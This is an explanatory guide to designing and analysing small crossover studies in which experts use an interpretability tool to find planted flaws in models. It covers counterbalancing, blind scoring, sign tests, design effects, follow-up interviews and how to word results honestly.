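People can also misjudge a tool they have used. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 software developers working on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. AI tools have improved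 greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' error is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions alone.

That study also shows that researchers can use random assignment in real work. The developers listed their tasks before the random draw, so access to AI couldn't affect which tasks they chose. A long-term study of an interpretability tool could do the same with experts' own questions about their models, if someone could check the answers. But Assor and Fekete note that long studies are difficult in high-pressure fields such as emergency care. A one-day test with known answers requires less of the experts.

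### A plan for six experts

Suppose six experts can each spare a day. The researchers prepare eight models, four with planted flaws (F1 to F4) and four clean ones (C1 to C4). Each expert examines all eight, four with the tool and four with their usual methods.

In a crossover design, every expert works in both conditions. Each expert is compared with herself, so having one brilliant expert on the panel does not favor either condition. The design also needs fewer people. According to Hornbæk (2013), in *Some Whys and Hows of Experiments in Human–Computer Interaction*, detecting a medium-sized difference 80% of the time takes about 64 people in each of two separate groups. With ten measurements per person, it takes about 25 in each group, or about 20 in total if everyone works in both conditions. Six experts are still too few to detect a medium-sized difference, so a crossover study with six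 suits a tool expected to make a large one.

An expert who has found a flaw can't search for it again, so each expert examines every model only once, and different experts examine the same model under different conditions. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) call this a counterbalanced design in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*.

| Expert | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1, F2, C1, C2 with the tool | F3, F4, C3, C4 without it |
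| 2 | F1, F2, C1, C2 without the tool | F3, F4, C3, C4 with it |
| 3 | F1, F3, C2, C4 with the tool | F2, F4, C1, C3 without it |
| 4 | F1, F3, C2, C4 without the tool | F2, F4, C1, C3 with it |
| 5 | F2, F3, C1, C4 with the tool | F1, F4, C2, C3 without it |
| 6 | F2, F3, C1, C4 without the tool | F1, F4, C2, C3 with it |

Experts 1 and 2 see the same models in the same order, but one starts with the tool and the other without it. The same is true of Experts 3 and 4, and of 5 and 6. Three people therefore examine each model with the tool and three without, and practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. The researchers draw lots to decide who gets which row, and shuffle the models within each half-day so that the flawed ones don't always come first. They don't tell the experts how many models are flawed, because an expert who knew the number could work out the last answers by elimination.

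Balancing the order doesn't remove every effect of order. Hornbæk warns of asymmetrical transfer, in which the first condition affects the second more in one order than in the other. An expert who starts with the tool might learn what kind of flaw to look for and then find similar ones without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. The researchers can check for this by comparing only the morning sessions, before anyone has switched, although that leaves just three experts in each condition. For small groups, *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends repeating trials within each person and pooling the results across people. This works best when the effect of a treatment wears off, but experts may retain what they learn from a tool.

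Radiology also has scarce experts and rare targets. US rules require makers of certain programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images to show that the programs improve readers' performance. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), notes that testing a program in ordinary practice may be impractical for a rare disease because it would take too many patients. Interpretability researchers can avoid the same difficulty by planting flaws in half the models, but this may make experts more suspicious than they would be at work. The guidance also warns that results can depend on whether readers see the marks from the start or only after looking for themselves. Before the study, researchers should decide when experts will see the tool's output and keep that timing the same for everyone.

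### Recording and scoring the answers

The experts have 45 minutes for each model. At the end they fill in a short form, which asks:

- whether the model has a flaw;
- how likely they think this is, from 0% to 100%;
- what the flaw is, and which input would reveal it.

An expert scores a hit when she calls a flawed model flawed and names the planted flaw. Naming a different flaw counts as a miss. Calling a clean model flawed is a false alarm. Before counting a false alarm, the researchers should test the model on the input the expert suggested, because she may have found a real flaw that nobody planted. They should decide in advance how to score such discoveries.

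The software records how long each answer took. Time should appear beside accuracy in the results, because people may finish sooner by checking less, as in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues.

The people who score the answers must not know which ones were written with the tool's help. An assistant removes the experts' names and any wording that reveals the condition, such as "feature 4,120 was active", and shuffles the 48 forms. Two people then score them separately, using a key that the researchers wrote before the first session. The key should cover borderline cases, such as whether "a metal object" counts as finding a hospital tag.

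Eight models take six hours, and training and an interview might take another two. If the researchers paid $150 an hour, as Becker and colleagues did, the experts' time would cost $7,200.

### What a result from six experts means

Suppose the study produced these invented results. Each expert examined two flawed and two clean models in each condition, so the highest possible score per condition is four.

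| Expert | Hits and false alarms with the tool | Correct | Hits and false alarms without it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 4 | 1 and 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 0 | 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 and 0 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 and 2 | 20 of 24 | 4 and 3 | 13 of 24 |

All six experts did better with the tool. A sign test shows how surprising this would be if the tool made no difference. Each expert would then be as likely to do better without the tool as with it, so the chance of all six doing better with it would be

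(1/2)^6 = 1/64.

A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all six do worse, so p = 2/64, or 0.031. (Some experts may get easier models with the tool, but their partners then get harder ones, so luck of this kind doesn't make six out of six more likely.)

The result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but only just. If Expert 6 had missed one more flaw with the tool, she would have scored two in both conditions. The sign test leaves out ties, so the result would have been five out of five, which gives p = 2/32, or 0.063. If five experts had done better and one had done worse, p would have been 0.22.

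Requiring all six experts to do better with the tool makes the test likely to miss a useful one. Suppose the tool raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 80%, and the answers are independent. Each expert still has a 19% chance of scoring the same with and without the tool and a 9% chance of scoring worse with it, so the chance that all six improve is only 13%. When all six do improve, their average improvement will be about 46 percentage points instead of the true 30, because only unusually good results reach significance.

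The experts' probability estimates can reduce the number of ties. For each condition, the researchers can subtract the average probability an expert gave to clean models from the average she gave to flawed ones. An expert's two scores will rarely be equal. However, the researchers must choose this measure before they see the results, and it doesn't show whether the expert named the right flaw. Even with few ties, each expert would need a 96% chance of doing better with the tool for there to be an 80% chance that all six do.

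### Why 48 trials are not 48 independent observations

The experts in the example gave 33 correct answers out of 48, or 69%. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. But a careful expert will tend to do better than a hasty one on all eight models, so each person's answers partly repeat the same information.

The design effect measures how much this matters. For an overall success rate, it is

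1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of trials per expert and r is the correlation between two trials by the same expert. With eight trials and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. The 48 trials are then worth about as much as 48/2.4 = 20 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 20 points.

Each additional trial per expert adds less information than the last. With 16 models each, the six experts would complete 96 trials, but these would be only as informative as 24 independent trials. At this correlation, six experts could not provide the equivalent of more than 30 independent trials, however many models each worked on. Twelve experts with eight models each would also complete 96 trials, equivalent to 40 independent ones.

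The comparison between conditions is less affected, because an expert's general ability cancels out when she works in both. But the tool may help some experts more than others, and reveal some flaws more clearly than others. If there are E experts and M models, the variance of the measured benefit, which reflects how much it would change from one study to the next, is

a/E + b/M + c/(E × M).

Here a is how much the benefit varies between experts, b is how much it varies between models, and c covers everything else. Adding models shrinks the last two terms but not a/E, and adding experts does not shrink b/M. Judd and colleagues show that increasing only the number of experts or only the number of models can therefore leave a study's power well below 100%, however large that number becomes. If the benefit varies about as much between experts as between models, increasing the smaller number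 usually helps more.

The sign test treats only the experts as a sample. Six out of six is evidence that similar experts would do better with the tool on these eight models, but it is weak evidence about other flaws. Some flaws may be much easier to reveal than others, as with the triggers that Casper and colleagues planted, so researchers should list the results for each flaw. Even if the tool helped with all four flaws, a sign test across flaws would give p = 2/16, or 0.125.

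The study can include more flaws by giving each pair of experts its own eight models. It would then cover 24 models, 12 of them flawed, without taking more of the experts' time. Judd and colleagues recommend this approach when each answer takes a lot of effort. The researchers would have to prepare three times as many models, which is easy for small image classifiers but could take months for language models with concealed objectives.

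### Using interviews to explain the scores

Expert 3 missed one flaw while using the tool. Suppose the tool had listed the feature that would have revealed it, one that responds to hospital tags, in third place. Her score can't show why she ignored that feature, but a screen recording and an interview might.

- She may never have scrolled down to it, in which case the tool should rank its results differently.
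- She may have seen it but taken it for noise, which suggests that the label or the examples were unclear.
- She may have understood it but assumed that a tag couldn't affect a diagnosis. A better display might not help with that, but training could.

The interviewer should wait until the expert has finished all eight models before discussing any of them, because talking about one flaw would help her find the next. The interviewer then plays back a recording of the test and asks what she made of the list. The interviewer reveals the flaw only after she has answered, since people who know the answer may wrongly remember having suspected it. The recording also removes the need for experts to think aloud during the test, and thinking aloud might make them more careful than usual.

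Correct answers also need explaining, because an expert may have found a flaw by trying a few inputs without using the tool. If that happened often, the higher scores with the tool would need another explanation. When an expert reports a flaw in a clean model, the interviewer can ask which part of the display was convincing, and the researchers can check whether it also appears for other clean models.

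Explanations from interviews are still hypotheses. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown they found, using 143 hours of labeled screen recordings along with interviews, surveys and other data. They found evidence for five reasons and against six, while the evidence on the other ten was mixed, unclear or absent. A small expert study will have far less data, but its researchers can at least check whether a recording agrees with what the expert remembers.

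### Wording the conclusion

Researchers can draft the possible conclusions before they collect any data, which makes it harder to adjust the claim to the result. For the invented results above, the conclusion might read:

Six experts each examined eight models. All six judged more models correctly with the tool than without it (sign test, p = 0.031). With the tool, they found 10 of 12 planted flaws and raised 2 false alarms on 12 clean models. Without it, they found 4 flaws and raised 3 false alarms. The study covered four planted flaws, so we do not know whether the tool helps with others or with flaws that arise in ordinary training.

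A mixed result needs both halves of the story:

> With the tool, experts found 10 of 12 planted flaws, compared with 5 without it, but they also raised 7 false alarms on 12 clean models, compared with 2. Four experts did better overall with the tool and two did worse (p = 0.69). The tool may have made experts more willing to report a flaw, but we have no evidence that it made them better at telling flawed models from clean ones.

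A null result should not become a claim that the tool is useless:

> Six experts judged 15 of 24 models correctly with the tool and 14 of 24 without it. Three did better with the tool, two did worse and one did equally well. We found no evidence that the tool helps. However, a study of this size would have had only about a 13% chance of a significant result even if the tool raised accuracy from 50% to 80%.

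Experts' opinions can follow in a separate sentence, such as "Five of the six said they would use the tool again," but they shouldn't replace a disappointing main result.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What does the abstract claim, and which measurement supports that claim?
2. Did anyone know the right answers independently of the tool?
3. Did the participants have the knowledge the task required, and had any of them helped to design the tool?
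4. What did people use when they didn't have the tool, and would a real user have had something better?
5. How many clean models did the experts see, and how often did they raise false alarms?
6. Could the people scoring the answers tell which ones came from the tool?
7. Did the analysis treat repeated answers from one expert as if they came from different people?
8. How many different flaws did the study include, and does the result depend on one of them?
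9. Did the researchers choose the main measure before they saw the data?
10. If the study found no difference, how large a difference could it have detected?
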